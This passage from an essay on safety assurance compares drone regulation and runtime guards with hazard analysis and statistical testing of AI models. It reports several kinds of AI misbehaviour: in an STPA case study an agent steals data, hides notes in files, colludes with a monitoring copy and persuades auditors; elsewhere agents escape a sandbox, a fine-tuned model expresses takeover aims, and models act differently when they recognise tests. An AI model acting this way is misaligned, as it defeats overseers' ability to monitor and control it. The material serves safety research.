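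Containment means the measures that keep the drone inside its permitted volume and buffer. Less reliable drones need stronger containment. If 50,000 people gather within a kilometre of the flight, the delivery drone needs medium containment at level II. At level IV it needs only low containment, because the operator has already given better evidence that the drone will stay under control.

The ninth step uses the assurance level to set requirements for 17 safety objectives, which include maintenance, crew training, radio links and protection against human error. At level II, for example, the operator does not have to show that essential parts meet an airworthiness design standard, but at level IV showing this is a requirement of medium strength.

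SORA rates each safeguard on its integrity (how much it reduces the risk) and its assurance (how certain that reduction is). The lower of the two determines the overall score, so an excellent parachute gets no credit if the only evidence is the operator's declaration. High assurance requires the authority, or a body it appoints, to check the claim.

Outside checks of the drone's design also become stricter as the level rises. National authorities may accept the designer's own statement up to level III. At level IV, EASA must issue a design verification report, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, as an airliner does. The final step is to assemble the claims and evidence into a portfolio, which is effectively a safety case for the flight.

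SORA defines acceptable risk more clearly than the AI frameworks that promise to "sufficiently minimize" it, but its numbers are less reliable than they may look. The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, says in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* that it is still working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind the targets. In the meantime, it assumes that applications using the method meet them. The target is also a rate, so a fleet that flies ten million hours a year could cause almost ten deaths a year and still comply. SORA also excludes security, so it does not assess the risk from a pilot who wants to hit a crowd.

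### Runtime assurance

Aviation certification normally requires engineers to specify a component's correct behaviour completely and verify that behaviour before the component flies. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, describes this as a serious barrier to autonomous aircraft. Software that plans a route through changing wind and traffic can encounter more situations than anyone can test.

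Runtime assurance avoids the need to verify all of that software. It has four parts:

- **A complex controller** flies the drone in normal conditions. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- **A monitor** checks a few measurable things, such as position, speed and height, against fixed limits.
- **A backup controller** can do something simple and well tested, such as brake, climb or land.
- **A switch** gives control to the backup when the monitor predicts that the drone is about to cross a limit.

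Engineers put most of their effort into verifying the simple parts, as they do with the protection envelope around a reactor. The industry standard ASTM F3269-21 covers this arrangement. Shield AI, which makes autonomous flight software, is building a version with several monitors to comply with the standard (Logan, 2025).

The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for the drone to stop before the boundary. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a forbidden area, the monitor and switch take half a second to react, and the backup slows the drone by 4 metres per second every second. The drone travels 10 metres before it begins to brake and another 50 before it stops. A monitor that triggers the switch only when the drone is 40 metres from the boundary will detect the danger too late to prevent the violation. Engineers also have to leave a margin for wind and for errors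 in the measured position.

In *Safe Experimentation With LLM-Controlled UAVs*, Harris (2025), technical head of SAIF Autonomy, which builds runtime assurance modules for drones, sets out requirements for such a system. He wants proof that each recovery action brings the drone to a safe state for the type of violation it addresses, and a fixed limit on how long the system takes to decide. The system should also avoid switching rapidly between controllers, which could destabilise the drone. One remedy is to return control to the complex controller only when the drone is well clear of the boundary.

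Runtime assurance protects only against violations that the monitor can detect. For example, a drone can stay within every limit on position, speed and height and still drop a parcel on someone.

### Geofences, lost links and flight termination

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross, and the monitor compares the drone's position with it. MathWorks' *NASA’s new technology paralyzes drones that enter restricted areas* describes a system with two boundaries. At the outer boundary, the system signals the drone to correct its course. If the drone continues to the inner boundary, the system disables it and forces it down before it reaches the restricted area.

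A lost-link procedure sets what a drone does when its radio connection to the pilot fails. Typically the drone waits briefly for the connection to return, then flies home or lands at a site the operator has chosen. The operator has to load these instructions before take-off because nobody can send new ones once the link is down.

As a last resort, the flight termination system cuts the motors, and may open a parachute, so that the drone comes down inside the ground risk buffer. SORA classifies an unplanned termination as a loss of control, even inside the permitted volume. Termination still makes sense because the operator has already assessed how many people are below. An emergency response plan covers what follows a crash, such as calling an ambulance. Runtime assurance therefore helps to prevent a crash, and the buffer, parachute and response plan limit the harm if one happens.

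### Drones with learned components

Some drones use neural networks, which learn from examples, to recognise objects or choose a route. Nobody writes down the rules such a network follows, so engineers cannot check them line by line.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) builds a safety argument for one learned component at a time. If the component is a network that detects people on the ground before an emergency landing, engineers first describe the drone, where it will fly and what the network does. They turn the hazard of landing on someone into a requirement, such as a maximum rate of missed people at a given height. They then collect images that represent flight conditions, train the network, and test it on images its developers have not seen. Finally, they install it in the drone and check that the whole system can cope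 with the network's mistakes. Each of the six stages produces evidence for the safety case.

The method makes the argument explicit, but it cannot ensure that the data are complete. If nobody thought to include people lying under beach umbrellas, the network may pass every test and still miss them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from York, proposes an argument that covers the whole system around an AI component.

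EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning takes a similar approach, which it calls learning assurance. Applicants define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. The guidance applies to systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It also assumes that the model stops learning before approval, so the version in flight is the one engineers tested.

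Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that evidence about the learned component can ever be strong enough by itself. They argue that when failures must be extremely rare, engineers need a thorough understanding of how a component works as well as test results, and nobody currently has that understanding for machine learning. They would trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. Engineers have long used similar methods for bought-in software of uncertain quality.

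This proposal is weakest when the guard depends on perception. A geofence needs only the drone's position, which satellites can provide, but a guard that keeps the drone from landing on a child has to recognise the child, which usually takes machine learning. Fog could then make the controller and its guard fail at the same time.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the problem and suggest ways to reduce it. Guards can use different sensors or different models from the controller, and simpler guards can check the more complex ones. Engineers can also divide the operating conditions into very narrow sets. For example, recognizing a landing site is much easier for a drone that lands only on a marked pad in daylight than for one that may land anywhere. These measures seem sensible, but part of the safety argument still depends on AI.

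### Language models at the controls

A language model is an even less predictable pilot than a network trained for one task, which makes it a demanding test for runtime assurance. John McDermid, director of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, reports in *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* that the company SAIF Systems has demonstrated controls that keep drones flown by language models out of no-fly zones. He emphasises that regulators can certify such controls by conventional means because the controls do not rely on the language model.

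Harris describes tests of SAIF Autonomy's module, which sits between the controller and the drone. In one scenario, a language model directed a search and the module kept the drone within the set limits. In others, where Harris does not say that a language model flew the drone, the module kept it out of no-fly zones that applied only at certain times, steered it east to avoid another aircraft before completing the mission, and made many small corrections to keep it inside a narrow corridor.

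The results show that the arrangement can work, but they give little evidence of how reliably, because Harris does not report how many flights the company made or how often the module had to intervene. The safety argument also depends on the module's components, but he lists verifying them as future work.

The tests also led to requirements that the language model give commands in a formal format, account for known no-fly zones when planning, and handle the module's refusal of a command. The last requirement is relevant to AI agents generally. OpenAI, for example, tests whether its agents try to bypass an explicit denial. On the drone, an independent module can enforce the refusal whatever the model does next.

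However, a geofence does not check whether the model's plan is good. A search drone can stay within its permitted airspace and still spend an hour on the wrong hillside while the missing person freezes. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning* (2025) proposes adding limits on the AI's reasoning and tries out the idea on search and rescue with small drones. It notes that there are established standards for safety envelopes, but engineers have no comparable guidance for defining or validating limits on reasoning.

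### Restricting what an AI model may do

When nobody can fully verify an AI system, its developers can follow a principle from drone regulation and restrict what the system may do until the evidence is strong enough for the remaining risk. A drone operator who lacks evidence can fly over fewer people. Similarly, a company could let an unproven AI agent read its accounts but leave the payments to an employee. OpenAI's staged deployment partly follows this principle.

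This approach works for drones because they operate within known limits. The operator can estimate how many people are below, the battery limits how far the drone can fly, and a crash affects a small area. An AI's answer explaining how to grow a dangerous virus has no comparable limits, because the harm depends on who reads it and what they do with it, perhaps months later in another country. McDermid also treats the two cases differently, recommending engineered controls first for AI that controls physical systems, with human monitoring as a backup. For general-purpose models used online, he thinks the only realistic approach at present is to test for broad kinds of harm and guard against them.

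Even where developers can set a boundary for an AI system, it may be harder to enforce than a drone's geofence. A drone does not look for flaws in its geofence, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox in July 2026. Dangerous content is also harder to measure than position. The filters used to detect it are learned models, like a drone's camera-based guard, and have the same weakness.

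Runtime assurance also needs a safe state to fall back on. A drone can usually land. A chatbot can refuse to answer, which is normally safe, but only if the filter detects the danger before the user receives the text. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may cause harm whether it stops or continues.

For general-purpose models, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. They warn that resilience does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible, though the same techniques could give early warning of trouble. If a developer can neither limit how a model is used nor give it a safe fallback, protection against such harm depends on the model behaving correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently provide adequate assurance that it will.

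## Can anyone list the ways a general-purpose model might fail?

Hazard analysis is the search for circumstances in which a system could cause harm. Engineers do it early because the later steps depend on it. A reactor's designers add emergency cooling because a broken pipe is on their list of hazards, and a drone operator plans a buffer because the drone might leave its permitted airspace. If a hazard is missing from the list, people can get hurt even when every safeguard works as intended.

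In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby report that accidents of modern aircraft have happened because the safety requirements did not deal with every hazard, never because engineers failed to build what the requirements called for. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

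### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system component by component. She asks how each one could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Part of the analysis for a workshop's compressed-air tank might look like this, with illustrative scores:

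| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Corrosion jams it shut | An overfilled tank bursts | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Pressure gauge | It reads too low | A worker overfills the tank | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Relief valve | A weak spring opens it early | The tank loses air and work stops | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

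The jammed valve has the highest score, so the engineer might test the valve more often. But the tank bursts when the gauge reads low and the valve is jammed at the same time, and the table has no row for that combination because FMEA considers failures one at a time.

The method works because each part has a job. An analyst who knows what a valve is for can work out what happens when it fails. She could also give a row to each filter, monitor and access check around a language model. But the model itself consists of billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and no engineer assigned any of them a particular job. She would have to treat the whole model as one component with a failure mode such as "gives a harmful answer", which is accurate but does not help her decide what to change.

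### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm instead. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for systems in which accidents can happen even when every component works.

The analyst first lists the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. She then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program. For each command, she looks for unsafe control actions, which means giving the command, omitting it, mistiming it or continuing it for the wrong length of time in a situation where that would create a hazard. Finally, she looks for possible causes of each unsafe control action, such as missing feedback or a controller's mistaken belief about the state of the system.

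Three Mile Island shows why STPA helps. An FMEA could include the stuck relief valve, but the emergency cooling worked until the operators cut it back. In STPA, their command to reduce cooling is the unsafe control action, and the valve's actual position is the missing feedback.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

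### STPA applied to an AI agent

Mylius analysed a language-model agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent writes code, runs experiments, reads and changes files in the company's code repository, and browses the web. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The analysis concentrates on one loss, theft of the company's intellectual property, and one hazard that could cause it, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company.

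The control structure includes people, software and several AI models. An employee gives the agent a task through a scaffold, the software that passes messages between the parts. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent both score the agent's work for suspicious behaviour, though the copy might collude with the agent. The scaffold sends suspicious work to a human auditor, or to another trusted model that can rewrite it. An automated code review checks the agent's requests for files. The "blue team", the staff who maintain these controls, can shut the agent down.

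For the shutdown command, Mylius identifies four unsafe control actions:

| Problem with the command | What happens |
|---|---|
| The team does not give it | The agent keeps running while it steals data |
| The team gives it without good reason | The agent stops although it has stolen nothing |
| The team gives it too late | The agent keeps running after an attempted theft |
| The team keeps it in force too long | The agent stays off after the team has fixed the problem |

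He explains why the shutdown comes late in his scenario. The team detects the attempted theft but is under pressure to finish important research, and it believes closer monitoring will be enough while the agent completes its task. Managers underestimate the harm a theft would do compared with a delay, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the head of research. The agent therefore keeps working, and the theft succeeds.

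No component fails in this scenario. The monitor raises the alarm, and the shutdown command would work if anyone gave it. A faster switch would not help, because the delay occurs before anyone gives the command. The remedy is to give someone the authority to stop the agent and to decide in advance when they must use it.

The analysis also found technical and human causes. A bug might leave the agent with memories that the scaffold was supposed to erase, and the scaffold cannot check whether they are gone. The agent might hide notes to itself in files it is allowed to edit. It might also persuade the auditor that malicious code is harmless, if the auditor is persuadable and the agent has a way to communicate with them.

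Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for the same scenario. Mylius presents several of these causes as new, but acknowledges that the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Mylius's study is good evidence that STPA can find organisational weaknesses that people overlook when they focus on the model.

Mylius's study is much weaker evidence that an analyst can find everything. Mylius worked from a published scenario, not a real company's system. He traced only four unsafe control actions in detail and did not estimate how likely any of them was. He also began with 18 hazards from a threat model that he assumed somebody had already developed. STPA can reveal many routes to a hazard on that list, but an analyst who starts from an incomplete list can follow every step correctly and still miss a danger. STPA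 also treats the model as a single box in the diagram, so it can help a company prepare for an agent that hides notes, but it doesn't show when or why an agent would do so.

### Why the list stays incomplete

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. They argue that general-purpose models cause difficulties almost throughout:

| Step | Example for an autopilot | Difficulty for a general-purpose model |
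|---|---|---|
| Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather and faulty sensors | The developer does not know where people will use it |
| State what the system should do | Hold a set altitude | This depends on the use |
| Analyse the hazards | The nose drops without a command | These also depend on the use |
| Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | They have to follow from the hazards |
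| Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Look for new hazards that the safeguards create | There is no complete list to check against |
| Specify how the system works | Describe how the autopilot holds its altitude | Nobody understands a learned model in enough detail |
| Build it and verify it | Review and test the software | Engineers cannot trace its behaviour back to a design |
| Argue that it is safe | Assemble the evidence for the regulator | The argument depends on all the other steps |

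The company that builds an application would have to do much of the early work, because the model's developer cannot work through what might go wrong in every customer's uses. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes, for example, can ask what happens if a summary leaves out an allergy. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that governments and developers have not explained how they chose the catastrophic risks they focus on. Other researchers who considered healthcare, law and education drew up very different lists.

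Narrower AI has some of the same problems. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to examine how nuclear sites could use AI, though Adelard's views are not necessarily the regulator's. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (Adelard, 2026) finds that hazard analysis is very difficult because AI systems lack a complete specification of correct behaviour. Engineers use machine learning for tasks such as recognising a person in an image because they cannot write rules that give the right output for every input. The training examples serve as the specification instead, and they may differ from what the designers meant.

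Without a specification, it can be hard even to say what counts as a failure. Adelard notes that an AI may reach its goal in a way its operators did not expect, and that they may be unable to tell a clever plan from a malfunction. A wrong answer may also be so plausible that nobody notices the error.

Engineers cannot trace a failure back through the design either. If an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can find the faulty line and change it. With a learned model, she has to change the training data or the training method, which can alter the model's behaviour on every input. Adelard therefore expects such repairs to introduce new errors, and concludes that, for now, an AI component cannot be as reliable as conventional software. That conclusion covers AI in nuclear operations, where engineers can control much of the surrounding system. Engineers have far less control over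 the system around a public chatbot, so its failures should be harder to list.

Adversaries make it harder to list the ways a system might fail because, unlike a flood, they can study the safeguards and try whatever the engineers left out. Security engineers therefore define a design basis threat, the kind of attacker a system must withstand. For a building, this might be a certain number of people with certain weapons. The threat is harder to define for a language model because anyone can try a new wording and share it if it works. An agent that tries to get around its own controls is also an adversary, and it may know those controls well.

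Finally, a list of the ways a model might fail goes out of date faster than one for a reactor. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new model may have capabilities the old one lacked, such as the ability to recognise that it is being tested.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a failure mode that nobody had listed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, by giving the finished model further training on examples of insecure code. A careful analyst might have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but it also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

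The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved 20% of the time on eight questions Betley and colleagues had chosen for their interesting answers, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved, although it is still high for a model used by millions of people.

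*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in the experiment's controls, where the training examples either contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context of the insecure code as well as the code itself.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that Betley and colleagues found all this by accident. In a pre-registered survey described in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts failed to predict the result. This is a bad sign for AI developers' hazard analysis because, as Mylius points out, the methods in their safety frameworks are mostly expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting.

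Later studies found that the effect is real but uneven. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models, comparing versions fine-tuned on secure and insecure code. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, including one about what the model would do if someone betrayed it. One large model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

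Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment fell in all four model families tested, but the two open-weight models were also large, with 235 and 397 billion parameters. A developer who had looked for new failure modes only in small models might have left this one off the list.

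The effect also depends on details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that particular behaviours can change greatly even when the overall rate of misalignment is low, so a developer who tracks only the overall rate could miss these changes.

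Developers can now do something about emergent misalignment because they know to look for it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the coding task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, stopping early avoided it and preserved at least 90% of the model's skill at the task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three other remedies made the misbehaviour less common, but particular prompts, including harmless ones, still triggered some of it.

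Li and colleagues argue that the effect is predictable. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each prompt was to the fine-tuning data. The more similar the prompt, the more "evil" the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would mean that more distant prompts always got less evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

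This is good evidence that emergent misalignment follows a pattern, but the researchers scored answers for evilness because others had already discovered the problem. A developer can use their method to help predict which prompts a known failure will affect, but not to work out which unknown failures to look for.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning brings out a malicious persona that the model already contains. Li and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because the internal patterns linked to misalignment differ between kinds of training data. When they identified the pattern in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. A fix for one version of a failure can therefore make another version worse.

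### Working backwards from the outcome

Engineers can sometimes prevent a harm without knowing everything that could cause it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material (the material that sustains the chain reaction). This is true whichever valve breaks and whatever the operators do. An AI developer could similarly list the outcomes it finds intolerable and work backwards to block every route to them.

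Mylius thinks a developer that already knows which hazards worry it most should concentrate on preventing those instead of trying to list every possible failure. Suppose the developer cannot tolerate an agent sending secret code to a stranger. The code has to leave through a network connection, on a storage device or with a person. If the developer closes all three routes, the code cannot leave, whether the agent acts out of malice, confusion or emergent misalignment.

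This reply is strong where the developer controls every route. The developer can still overlook one, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026, but a list of exits from a computer is much shorter than a list of everything a model might do. Engineers also have experience securing such exits.

The reply is weaker when many of the steps leading to harm are outside the developer's control. To make a pathogen, a person might combine a model's answers with textbooks, another company's model and a colleague's help. The developer can block an obviously dangerous answer, but it may not recognise an ordinary one that supplies the last missing step.

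Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI developers could draw up a design basis, as nuclear engineers do, but warn that it may be difficult to find a set of events that covers enough of the possibilities. Engineers can rank tsunamis by height, but deceptions have no similar scale, so a model that can withstand the worst one may still fail against a lesser one. A list of intolerable outcomes may also omit minor harms that become intolerable when a model repeats them millions of times.

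### Restricting the use

The other reply is to give the model a narrower job. Adelard describes systems that are safe whatever the AI does, because something simpler limits its output. For example, an AI might adjust a plant's controls within a range where engineers have shown every combination of settings is safe. A physical stop could prevent a valve from opening too far, or a robot could work in an area where it cannot cause a hazard.

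When limits placed around the AI are enough to keep the system safe, nobody has to list the AI's internal failures. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe within the same limits, so the operator still has to show that the AI is worth using.

Listing the ways a system might fail works best when it has few possible outputs. A setting stored as a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, and a computer can check them all. A 20-word answer made from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible forms. Most of them are nonsense, but no one could check the rest one by one.

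Engineers can sometimes allow a wider range of outputs if they can check each one before anybody uses it. An AI that proposes designs for a machine part can be wrong most of the time, provided that conventional software reliably identifies a good design. Runtime guards for drones also rely on answers being easier to check than to produce. Checking helps much less with advice on an unfamiliar experiment, where it may take as much expertise as writing the advice.

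Restriction also makes a general-purpose model less useful. Adelard notes that limiting an AI to inputs that engineers have already tested would sacrifice much of its ability to deal with new ones. For some jobs, that loss is acceptable. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices into ten folders can list what happens when an invoice goes into the wrong folder. But the developer that sells the same model to the public for almost any purpose cannot rely on that company's analysis, and if the model is open-weight, the developer cannot enforce a restriction at all.

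## How much can tests and calculations show about rare harms?

A developer that cannot list every way its model might fail can still test the model and count the failures. Counting works well when failures are common. If a model gives harmful answers to 50 out of 1,000 requests, its failure rate is around 5%, and another thousand similar requests will probably produce a similar rate. When a harm is rare, tests usually find no failures, and that result is harder to interpret.

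### The rule of three

Suppose each request has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the requests are independent. One request passes with probability 1 − p, so n requests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, a statistician looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

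p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Passing a thousand tests cannot show whether a model will never fail or will fail 3,000 times in the next million requests.

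The test time needed becomes impractical for the most dangerous systems. Some aviation standards require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) mentions this target as an example of what other industries demand. Showing by testing alone that a system meets it would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. If one copy failed during the test, the combined running time needed would rise to about 540,000 years.

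Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish such low failure rates. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if someone starts with no useful opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only about 50%.

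A popular chatbot gathers experience much faster than an aircraft. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), so three billion requests could arrive within days. But these requests come from real use, so the public bears the risk while the developer collects the data. The developer also has to recognise every failure among billions of answers, and some failures may look like ordinary help with chemistry homework.

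### How engineers make up for too few tests

Engineers combine test results with other evidence. Suppose an engineer has checked a short program line by line and is 99% sure that it does not contain a certain fault, which would make one request in 1,000 fail. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that the fault exists drops from 1% to about 0.05%, and the probability that the next request fails because of it is about one in 2 million. The tests alone would support only an upper bound of one in 1,000. The result depends heavily on how sure she was before the tests. If she had been only 50% sure, both probabilities would be about a hundred times higher.

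Simple designs make it easier to justify that initial confidence, because an engineer can examine a relief valve or a short monitoring program completely. Redundancy also helps, as with the diesel generators. Two independent guards that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together once in 100 million. An engineer can support each guard's figure with 30,000 clean tests, whereas testing the pair directly would take 300 million. But Butler and Finelli warned that engineers cannot assume software failures are independent, or establish this by testing at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even a combination of tests and other evidence could justify a figure like 10⁻⁹ for complex programs.

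The developer of a general-purpose model is in a worse position than any of these engineers. Nobody can read through a language model and become 99% sure that a fault is absent, so the developer has to rely more on tests.

### Why AI models break the assumptions

The rule of three works only if the tests resemble later use, the model doesn't change, and it behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

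Attackers do not choose requests at random. Once a jailbreak spreads, they may use its wording thousands of times in the following week, even if none of the developer's thousand tests included it.

Even innocent rewording can make a model much more likely to answer a question harmfully. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful questions from a public benchmark and had another AI model paraphrase each one 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question as originally worded, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the worst of the 25 paraphrases, it was 19%, about 200,000 times as high.

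Repeating the same question also helps an attacker, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. When the researchers had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 313 questions once, always choosing the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These were small open-weight models without the filters that surround a commercial chatbot, but the results show that asking each question once can miss many of the questions a model will sometimes answer harmfully.

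A clean record also applies only to the model the developer tested. Developers replace models within months, and *Emergent Misalignment* showed that a little further training can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to that training. Tests of the old model are useful evidence about the new one only if there is good reason to think the two behave alike.

Finally, some models recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During one experimental training run, the rate at which the model recognised that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that this recognition changed models' behaviour, with fewer covert actions when models identified a situation as a test and more when they did not. The percentages come from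 a single run more than a year ago, so they are a poor guide to how often current models recognise tests.

Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so that only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence. If it recognises 20.6% of a thousand tests, 794 remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.3% to 0.38%. If it recognises 99%, ten remain and the bound rises to about 26%. The tests for the most serious harms may be the easiest to recognise, since a developer has to invent the scenario in which an agent could, for example, take over a power station. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so researchers who rely on that reasoning may undercount the tests it recognises.

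### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers can sometimes do better than the rule of three because a language model provides more information than a pass or fail. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can measure how close it came to giving a harmful answer even when it refused.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict what will happen when a model receives far more requests than anyone has tested. For each test request, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the request produces a given behaviour. They use the ten highest probabilities to see how the maximum grows as the number of requests increases. The growth is close to a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale, so they extend the line to a larger number of requests.

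The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models using requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of sample sizes, 72% were, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Such forecasts are useful for giving a developer early warning of a behaviour it has not yet seen, but less useful for showing that the risk is below a fixed limit.

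In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific sentence, not of harmful instructions in general. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample, and the later requests always came from the same source as the earlier ones. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the risk of a single request. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. For example, suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. The researchers count each appearance of the answer as one-thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, they would expect to see it 50 times, which counts as 0.05 failures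 and gives an estimate of 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

On five small models, the estimates mostly agreed with sampling each question 10,000 times. By the rule of three, however, 10,000 harmless answers can only rule out rates above 3 × 10⁻⁴, so direct sampling could not confirm an estimate such as 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. The method also needs access to the model's parameters and another AI model to classify answers as harmful or not. The researchers have not yet applied it to long conversations or to models that reason before answering.

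*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated even smaller probabilities, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, but only in models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model's choice of a particular next word, not an actual harm. The method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones, each of which a researcher can measure with a modest sample. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can consist of six steps that each happen one time in ten.

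Parulekar and Liu found that older methods err in opposite directions. Some often find no input that triggers the event and so estimate its probability as zero, which a reader could mistake for proof of safety, while another tends to overestimate. The new method was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the method that overestimates could do better when underestimates counted much more. They therefore recommend choosing a method based on which error would do more harm. If the event could be catastrophic, that means accepting some false alarms to avoid underestimating the risk.

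All of these estimates depend on which requests people will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for estimating how often prompts from an explicit distribution make a model use extreme amounts of resources, without the researcher seeing the model's parameters. Across ten open-weight and two frontier models, the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the choice of prompts. A company can't control whether attackers' prompts resemble the ones it chose for its tests.

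### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Sampling can estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but not how often the answer leads to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover the whole route by adapting the probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear engineers use for reactors. Assessors work through a spreadsheet:

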